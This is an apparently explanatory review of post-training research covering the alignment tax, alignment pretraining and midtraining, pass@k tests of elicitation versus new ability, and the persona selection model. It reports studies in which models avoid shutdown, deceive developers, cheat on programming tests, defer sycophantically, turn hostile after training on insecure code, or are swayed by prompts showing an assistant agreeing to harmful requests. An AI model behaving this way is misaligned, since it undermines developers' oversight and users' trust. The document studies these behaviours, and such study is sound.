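| Test | Baseline (%) | With trait data (%) | Tax in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
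| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 76.2 | −4.7 (−7.1 to −2.2) |
| HMMT | 66.2 | 71.0 | −4.8 (−10.7 to 1.1) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.4 | 30.5 | −7.1 (−9.4 to −4.8) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −1.2 (−5.9 to 3.5) |

The tax is clearly negative on GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Pro, but the interval includes zero on the other two tests. The baseline is a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning rather than a base model, which makes the comparison more useful for deciding whether to include alignment data.

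The researchers claim only that the alignment gains need not reduce ability, and their caution is justified. They report no repeated training runs, so the intervals probably do not cover chance variation between runs. They also give no scores on these four tests for the model with the generic reward. The trait conversations include mathematical proofs, engineering problems and scientific reasoning, and practice with those might have helped regardless of what the grader rewarded. A model that cheats less on programming tests might also write more fixes that work, which would be a benefit of alignment itself, but the experiment does not test this.

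### Stories about well-behaved AI in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added alignment data much earlier and found a small positive tax. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added about 1% more text in the form of synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In these documents, the AI could, for example, avoid being shut down or deceive its developers, but it chooses not to.

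The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. The base model trained without the added text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with it. On scenarios that had no matching documents in the training data, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they were tested with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained without the added text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with it.

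Tice and colleagues report that the post-trained models' average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. Calculated from the individual scores, the larger drop is about 4.6 points. Most of it comes from 11-point drops on each of two tests, ARC-Easy, which asks science questions, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. The score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, stayed at 62%.

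The alignment content may not have caused this loss. Adding the documents late in training lowered the MMLU score by 6 points but ARC-Easy by only 2, nearly the opposite of what happened when they appeared throughout. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, and the order of the data also changed in the model that lost the most. They suggest that any added text might have lowered the scores, because other researchers had tuned the original data mixture to do well on several of these tests. Training a version with the same amount of artificial text on an unrelated subject would test this.

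### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is additional training on ordinary documents after most of pretraining and before post-training. One copy of the model trained on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another trained on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions, with no safety training.

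The three models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or on programming problems from the website Codeforces, so this experiment found no alignment tax, positive or negative.

The documents had the expected effect on the scenarios from Tice and colleagues' study, though a smaller one. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI was usually no better aligned than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Both did at least as well as the model without midtraining. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tasks, where a model acts over several steps. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. However, the model without midtraining was given no other text in place of the documents, so the extra training itself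 could also have helped.

Midtraining can also have a strong effect that a small amount of fine-tuning undoes. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fair rules or for maximum profit. After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, and fine-tuning on examples consistent with both motives, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, though the model still described and endorsed the charter when asked about it.

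Midtraining may work better as preparation for alignment training than as a replacement for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss the written specification for their behaviour, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. They report substantially less misbehaviour in agent tasks. OpenAI gave its models no alignment training after the documents, which may be one reason its result was weaker.

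## Repeated sampling as a test of new ability

A single score can't show whether the gain that Jagadeesh and colleagues found on graduate-level science questions is capability creation or elicitation. The model may have learned to answer questions it couldn't answer before, which would be creation, or it may now reliably answer ones it used to get right only occasionally, which would be elicitation.

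One way to test whether training added new ability is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, the training probably made the model more reliable without adding new ability. Researchers have run this test many times since 2025 and still disagree about the results. Their experiments train models to give correct answers, usually in mathematics or programming, rather than to be helpful, honest or harmless, so the results are only indirect evidence about alignment training.

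### Reweighting what a model already produces

RLHF and many other kinds of reinforcement learning reward a model for good responses and penalise it for moving away from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write this as a search for the probabilities *q* that maximise

average of R(x, y) − β × D_KL(q(y|x) ‖ p₀(y|x))

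Here *R* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, p₀ is the starting model's probability for that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

The ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A response with a probability of zero stays at zero, but a rare response can become common if its reward is high enough. It becomes as likely as a response that was originally a thousand times more likely if its reward is higher by β × ln(1000), or about 6.9β. Li and Liu point out that such a shift can look sudden and produce a large gain on a benchmark, even though the model could already give the response.

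If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so ideal reweighting never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Raising the model's success rate on a problem from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 60% (odds of 3 to 2) requires a factor of 28.5. The same factor would raise a success rate of 2% on another problem to 37%.

Real training differs from this ideal because it can only reward responses that the model writes. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and ignoring its extra term for pretraining text, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply a response's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. The formula could therefore make an extremely rare response dominant, but in practice training would never sample it. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training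 on one problem can improve or worsen its answers to another.

### Accessible support

A language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so almost any response is possible in principle. Li and Liu therefore ask whether the model can produce it in practice. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, searching and training. They call it elicitation when behaviours already in this set become more probable, and creation when the set grows.

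Some behaviours in the set appear in ordinary use, while others turn up only after many attempts. A third group, such as difficult proofs or tasks that use several tools, requires a long series of unlikely steps. More sampling alone doesn't reliably produce these behaviours, and Li and Liu argue that training must add something, such as rewards for intermediate steps or a search that retains promising partial solutions. The last group requires information the model doesn't have.

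On this view, the training method alone doesn't determine whether an ability is new. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the example answers come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit an existing one. The definition's weakness is that it depends on the budget. Li and Liu accept this and say that accessible support has no single correct measure.

### Pass@k on two problems

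The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to two invented problems, one that training helps with and one that it harms.

| | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 64 attempts | Trained, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | 96% | 100% |
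| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Average | 3.5% | 30% | 84% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average score is more than eight times the base model's. The base model overtakes it at 21 attempts and is far ahead at 64, because it has some chance of solving both problems. Both averages are correct, but the one-attempt average measures how often each model succeeds, while the 64-attempt average measures how many problems it can solve at all.

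In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw *n* responses, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 2 correct responses out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Both got the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models were ahead when *k*, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems,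 the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it during training, using competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
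| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Even on the problems it practised, the model solved slightly fewer with 256 attempts than it had before training. But losses early in training are small and depend on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model on new problems at 256 attempts, and all six did so on MATH-500. Except after long training, then, the evidence that training added little at large *k* is stronger than the evidence that it took much away.

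These runs had no penalty for moving away from the base model. When the researchers added one, the model did about as well with one attempt and much worse with 128 attempts. So the penalty in the reweighting formula can't explain why the trained model stayed within the base model's limits. A better explanation is that the model learned only from its own responses.

The same fact may explain why some problems became unsolvable. The researchers sampled eight responses to each problem. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight will be wrong in 85% of cases, and algorithms that compare the responses with each other then learn nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. In its simplified mathematical model, training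 can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one.

Other comparisons gave similar results. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that more questions had a verified solution only before training than only after it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29.

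Yue and colleagues did find that a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k*. This makes sense if the stronger model's solutions contain methods that the smaller one would not have found. The result also shows that the test can detect an increase in ability.

### Lucky guesses

The simplest objection is that a model with enough attempts will get some answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting a problem only if at least a fraction τ of the responses are correct. In the invented example, the base model covers both problems if τ is 2% but neither if τ is 10%, while the trained model covers one at either threshold.

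*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept pass@k but required the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer. Another language model checked each solution several times. On this measure, a trained 32B Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on easier tests, and there was none on Minerva.

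They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a share *p* of responses contain sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer with probability *a*, while flawed reasoning does so with probability *b*. If the algorithm scores each response by how far its reward is above the group's average, in units of the standard deviation σ, then a response with sound reasoning scores on average

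(1 − p)(a − b) / σ

Training makes sound reasoning more common whenever it leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. But when Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier practice problems correctly, yet it still used flawed reasoning for many of them.

Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the catching up. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also had sound solutions for five of six AIME problems. These samples are small, but the researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. However, the programming models had already had instruction tuning or similar training, so that comparison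 did not start from a true base model.

### Longer training and unfamiliar problems

Perhaps the training was too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained models for many more steps than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), it expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters. NVIDIA says performance plateaus remain a problem after ProRL, and Wen and colleagues report that NVIDIA's researchers also saw a loss of ability as measured by pass@k.

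More training steps alone are unlikely to be the answer, because in Yue and colleagues' experiment the results at 256 attempts got worse as training continued. The kind of problem seems to matter more. Their base model could already solve about two thirds of the problems given enough attempts, which left less for training to add. "RL Grokking Recipe" used artificial families of problems that call for unfamiliar strategies, and a model trained in stages reached a perfect score on one family.

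### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "hello" gives "oleh". They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to carry out each function from its name alone. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final string, and tested the model on combinations of functions that it had not seen combined in this second stage.

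Reinforcement learning on single functions hardly helped the model with combinations. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised its accuracy on combinations of three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs never raised accuracy on combinations of three above 2.6%. So the gain required both training on pairs and using reinforcement learning to do it.

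On the harder problems, the pass@k results were the reverse of Yue and colleagues'. When problems involved one or two functions, the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When they combined five, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Before this training, most of the model's wrong answers to three-function problems ignored the combination. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

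This is the best evidence here for capability creation. The untrained model could solve many of the pairs given enough attempts, so rewarding those solutions was ordinary reweighting. But training on pairs also improved the model on longer combinations that it had almost never solved, and the reweighting formula doesn't account for that transfer. The training also helped with Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, but only if the model had first learned the game's basic moves. In that case, accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35%.

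The experiment does not rule out every form of elicitation, since a better prompt might have closed part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, and they cite an earlier study in which worked examples alone improved a model's ability to combine skills. They also acknowledge that skills in real mathematics or programming are less neatly separated than the functions in the experiment.

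Similar studies differ on how much the model must know first. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that the improvement rarely carried over to problems that required combining two of them. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model failed in the same way when trained only on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same failure on tasks with lists and other data structures.

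A result from *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with that of Yuan and colleagues. Its models learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems through reinforcement learning, but only if their earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Otherwise the training achieved nothing, even though the models knew the individual steps. One likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes solved by itself. Models that had not seen chains of two may never have solved a longer chain, so there was no success to reward.

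### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

The limit may instead come from what happens before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters from scratch and saved copies during training. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and after supervised fine-tuning to others, using problems similar to GSM8K.

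Direct reinforcement learning improved results at both 1 and 32 attempts. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from about 2% to 18%. Fine-tuning the model first raised the score at 32 attempts, but reinforcement learning then lowered that score slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies happens only when reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning.

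That conclusion goes too far, since many of Yue and colleagues' models went straight from base model to reinforcement learning and still fell behind at large *k*. The Qwen models' pretraining data may have contained questions followed by their answers, which would have acted like fine-tuning, but this is only a guess. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, fewer than many of the other base models needed to catch up. Some runs failed completely at the earliest checkpoints, and the researchers report the ones that worked.

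Their results on other subjects are more directly relevant to the alignment tax. Across six general tests outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. In the trlX experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness data, most of the tax likewise came from fine-tuning.

### What the base model can already do

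Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates ability depends on the model's state before training. Qu describes that state with two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it carries out the individual steps when told which step to take. Qu sets coverage at the success rate of the weakest step, so a model that completes three necessary steps 99%, 95% and 40% of the time has a coverage of 40%.

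If both measurements are high, training should mainly make the model more reliable, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. If the model can do the individual steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so, as in Yuan and colleagues' work. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu gave three small models different amounts of fine-tuning, then the same reinforcement learning on problems that mixed the two operations. The table shows the percentage of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

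| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the problems that mixed the two. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models, which had no successes to learn from. A hundred mixed examples were enough for reinforcement learning to start improving them.

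Gemma rose from 0% to 50% without any mixed examples, which seems to break the rule. But before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, it would be expected to solve fewer than one of the 150 test problems, so a score of 0% could easily occur even if the model had some ability. Those few successes in training were enough for it to learn a method that worked on half of the new problems. When measured with 64 attempts per test problem, this counts as creating a new ability, but the learning began with solutions that the model could already produce.

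The experiment provides much stronger evidence for Qu's measure of full-solution support than for coverage. Models that learned G only from 300 mixed examples still failed almost every time when asked to do G alone, so their measured coverage was close to zero. Yet they evidently had the skill, because they used G correctly inside longer solutions and improved a great deal with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that coverage has not yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support does not, and that an experiment on small models with two simple operations is far simpler than real mathematics.

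### From correct answers to human feedback

The reweighting formula applies most directly to RLHF, because InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistants were trained with the penalty it assumes. For InstructGPT, the formula describes only the changes that reinforcement learning made after supervised fine-tuning. Li and Liu expect that the base model already readily produces much of the behaviour involved in instruction following, formatting and style, which fits how much URIAL achieved with a prompt and LIMA with a thousand examples.

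Qu's finding that training needs an occasional success is less likely to apply in the same form to RLHF. A program that checks mathematics gives eight wrong answers the same reward, but a reward model usually gives them eight different scores. RLHF can therefore improve answers gradually without ever sampling a very good one. However, because the scores predict what people will prefer, a model can learn to give more convincing answers that are no more correct.

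Pass@k is also hard to apply to helpfulness, because no program can check whether an answer is helpful. Researchers could use a reward model to pick the best of many answers, but the more answers it scores, the more likely it is to pick one it has overrated, much as extra attempts at a mathematics problem allow more lucky guesses. Researchers can still test aligned models on tasks with checkable answers, but Anthropic's HumanEval results show that they need to vary the base model's prompt as well as the number of attempts.

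## Selecting a competent persona

Anthropic's base code model wrote better programs when its prompt presented the author as an assistant who had already tested the code. This may be because a base model can write as many different people, some skilled and some not, and the prompt made a skilled one more likely. Post-training may make this change permanent, so that the model writes as a competent character unless the prompt calls for a different one. Its test scores would then rise even if it had learned nothing new about the subject.

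### From simulators to the persona selection model

A writer known as janus set out an early version of this idea in "Simulators", an essay from September 2022. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, janus argued that language models like GPT were unlike the systems earlier writers on AI safety had imagined, which would pursue goals, carry out orders or answer questions. janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compared the difference between them to the difference between the laws of physics and the things those laws govern.

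Next-token prediction doesn't favour clever characters over foolish ones. If a prompt seems to have been written by a confused person, the most accurate continuation will be confused too. A model that predicts text better can therefore give worse answers, which fits the finding that larger versions of GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions more often on TruthfulQA.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate characters based on the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its data, and that post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They gave the idea its current name but don't claim to have originated it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) traces it back to janus and to similar work by Andreas (2022) and Shanahan et al. (2023).

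*The Persona Selection Model* formalizes persona selection using probabilities. A base model implicitly holds many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, including helpful, rude and manipulative versions. Each training example is evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's response and away from the others. Training still leaves a range of possible characters, so a prompt with enough examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests can outweigh the training and make the model agree too.

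Marks and colleagues mostly discuss traits such as honesty and malice, but they also cover skill. They describe a common view among AI developers that a base model can write good code but often doesn't, because good code is not always the most likely continuation.

### An expert and a novice

Suppose a base model writes as an expert 30% of the time and as a novice 70% of the time. The expert answers 90% of questions correctly and the novice 40%. The model's score is

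0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 40% = 55%

If post-training raises the expert's share to 95%, the score becomes

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

The model has gained 32.5 points, although neither character knows anything new. Selection alone could never take it past 90%, the expert's own score.

A prompt can also change the mixture. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the author is an expert:

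new odds = old odds × (chance an expert would write this / chance a novice would)

A correct worked example multiplies the odds of the expert by 90/40, or 2.25. Five correct examples raise the expert's share from 30% to 96%, slightly more than post-training did. A single wrong example divides the odds by six, which cuts the expert's share from 30% to 7% and the score to 43%.

Post-training should therefore help most when the prompt leaves the author's skill unclear, and much less when the prompt already makes it clear. FLAN's translation results fit this prediction, since tuning helped far less once the prompt contained examples. However, examples also show a model what the task is, so the same pattern would appear even if the author's skill were irrelevant.

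The mixture would also make a base model catch up quickly under repeated sampling. If each attempt draws a new author, the model would have a 30% chance per attempt of correctly answering a question that only the expert can answer, and a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts.

### Selection and elicitation

Training could elicit abilities one at a time, or without changing the model's persona. For example, a model that learns to put its final answer where the grader checks for it will score higher, but its persona may stay the same.

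The claim that post-training selects a persona is a more specific account of how it elicits abilities. Characters have many traits that go together, so training on one trait should change others that don't appear in the training data. The elicitation claim alone gives no particular reason to expect this.

Even if post-training selects a persona, it can do more than elicit existing skills. Marks and colleagues accept that it can also teach new ones, such as the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools. No character in the pretraining data knew this syntax, and on their account the model learns that the Assistant knows it.

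### Buggy code and broad changes from narrow training

The most direct evidence about skill comes from code models, which write worse code when the prompt contains bugs. A wrong example has the same effect in the calculation above. It is harder to explain why Anthropic's RLHF models did no better than their base models on such prompts. In the invented example, the trained model would still score 78% after one wrong answer, 35 points ahead of the base model. After three wrong answers it would score 44%, only 4 points ahead. So Anthropic's result fits selection if the bugs were strong evidence of a careless author, or if RLHF shifted the mixture less than in the example. A simpler explanation is that the models copied patterns in the code without representing an author.

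Copying explains less of what happens when researchers train a model on a narrow task. Marks and colleagues describe work by Betley et al. (2025), who trained models to insert security flaws into code when users asked for ordinary programming help. The models also began to say they wanted to harm people. When other researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer had this broad effect. The same code suggests an obedient programmer if the user asked for it and a hostile one if the user didn't. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states.

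Changes of this kind can also be for the better, as when OpenAI's training on health conversations reduced cheating on programming tasks.

A LessWrong commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so a model that stayed friendly after training on it would also have seemed to confirm the view. One of the authors replied that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file when nobody asked for that.

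The author also pointed out that malice only has to become more common than it was before training. If 1% of possible characters are malicious, and they are ten times as likely as the others to write such code, one example raises their share to about 9%. Most answers would still be harmless, and the author notes that broadly malicious behaviour is rare in these models. The commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away, but still has a good point that most of this evidence came before the formal statement of the theory, and that predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

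### Personas inside the model

Researchers have also looked for personas in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Marks and colleagues summarise several such studies from 2025. Wang et al. found a pattern of activity that had become stronger in versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made misaligned. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The model misbehaved more when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern and less when they weakened it.

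Chen et al. found similar patterns, called persona vectors, for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and training data both shifted a model along the same vectors, as one would expect if prompting and training select characters in the same way. Lu et al. identified a direction, the Assistant Axis, that has the Assistant at one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. The axis is already present in the base models, where it seems to represent such people.

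Later work supports the claim that these patterns come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona vectors from early checkpoints of a base model and used them to steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the activations of both base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

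A persona can also be available without showing in a model's behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added material about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, and a model trained without the material scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning designed to bring out the persona.

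These studies are good evidence that post-training reuses characters from pretraining, but they concern values, emotions and manners far more than skill. The vector for making things up is the closest they come to studying accuracy. They don't show that moving a model towards the Assistant would improve its exam results. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may find a disproportionate number of patterns inherited from pretraining, because these may be easier to interpret than new ones.

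### What happens to answer retrieval

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared how the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version arrive at answers to multiple-choice science questions from MMLU. They studied attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another.

The researchers ran each question in its plain form, with a sentence asserting a wrong answer, and with the letters of two options swapped. They then copied a single head's output from the plain run into one of the others and measured how far the model moved back towards its original choice:

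effect = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_plain − D_changed)

*D* is the model's preference for the original letter over the new one. An effect of 0 means copying the head's output did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original choice. Heads with a large effect when the letters are swapped help retrieve the answer. A separate group of heads in earlier layers matters only when the prompt states an opinion.

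Post-training hardly changed answer retrieval. The ten strongest retrieval heads had an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the instruct model. But for the ten strongest opinion heads of the instruct model, the average rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Most of the important heads of both kinds were the same before and after post-training.

This is consistent with tuning changing how the model uses the prompt while leaving its knowledge unchanged. However, the researchers kept only questions that both models answered correctly when nobody stated an opinion. This excluded any question that only the tuned model could answer, so the comparison could not have detected new knowledge. It also covers only one pair of models.

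The change they did detect is not an increase in competence either, because the opinion heads make a model go along with a wrong suggestion. In the main experiment, at least one wrong suggestion changed the instruct model's answer on 32.8% of the questions it otherwise answered reliably. If post-training selected a character here, it selected a more deferential one, and a deferential expert can score worse than a stubborn one when the user is mistaken.

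### Telling a model that it is an expert

A prompt such as "You are an expert in biology" did not raise accuracy in several tests, although it should if the choice of character matters so much. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that short expert descriptions lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and long ones to 66.3%. It also cites a 2024 study by Zheng et al. that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

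The same kind of prompt improved other qualities. On MT-Bench, scores out of 10 rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but fell by 0.65 for coding. On one test, a prompt describing a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that expert prompts strengthen habits learned in instruction tuning, such as tone and format, but interfere with recalling facts. In models trained on another model's written reasoning, nearly any persona, relevant or not, improved answers on reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt rather than to expertise.

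Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, obtained somewhat better results with nine models and 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Expert personas matched to the individual question helped most. For a question about the Minoans, for example, an expert in Minoan civilisation worked better than an expert in history. However, each step towards a narrower speciality added only 0.8 points on average.

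The small gains are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because all these models had already been instruction-tuned. In the invented example, the trained model already writes as an expert 95% of the time, so a perfect prompt could add only 2.5 points. The theory predicts a large gain from such prompts in base models, which neither study tested. Anthropic's prompt for its base code model comes closer to testing this, though it gave the model sample conversations as well as a character.

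The losses are harder to explain by selection, because an expert should not know less than an assistant with no stated expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Such details don't indicate a person's ability, so the models were evidently reacting to something else in the wording.

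Prompts that describe an uneducated person can test whether a persona also lowers accuracy. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy often rose with the level of education in the prompt. Across all nine models, though, each level added only 0.7 points, so the five steps from no education to a graduate degree would add about 3.5 points. That is much smaller than the 50-point gap between the invented expert and novice. Perhaps post-training makes it hard for a model to write as someone inept, or a short description isn't enough to change how well it works out an answer.

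### Where selection falls short

Some mistakes don't resemble those of any person, expert or novice. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the equation in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor given contradictory stage directions. They attribute other odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the limits of the underlying model, which may portray a competent character badly. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because poor portrayal could explain almost any failure.

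Post-training can also change text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to ask a simple probability problem (heads) or request help poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances. A change in the Assistant's character does not by itself explain why the user's coin would land on the side the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas account for all of an assistant's behaviour.

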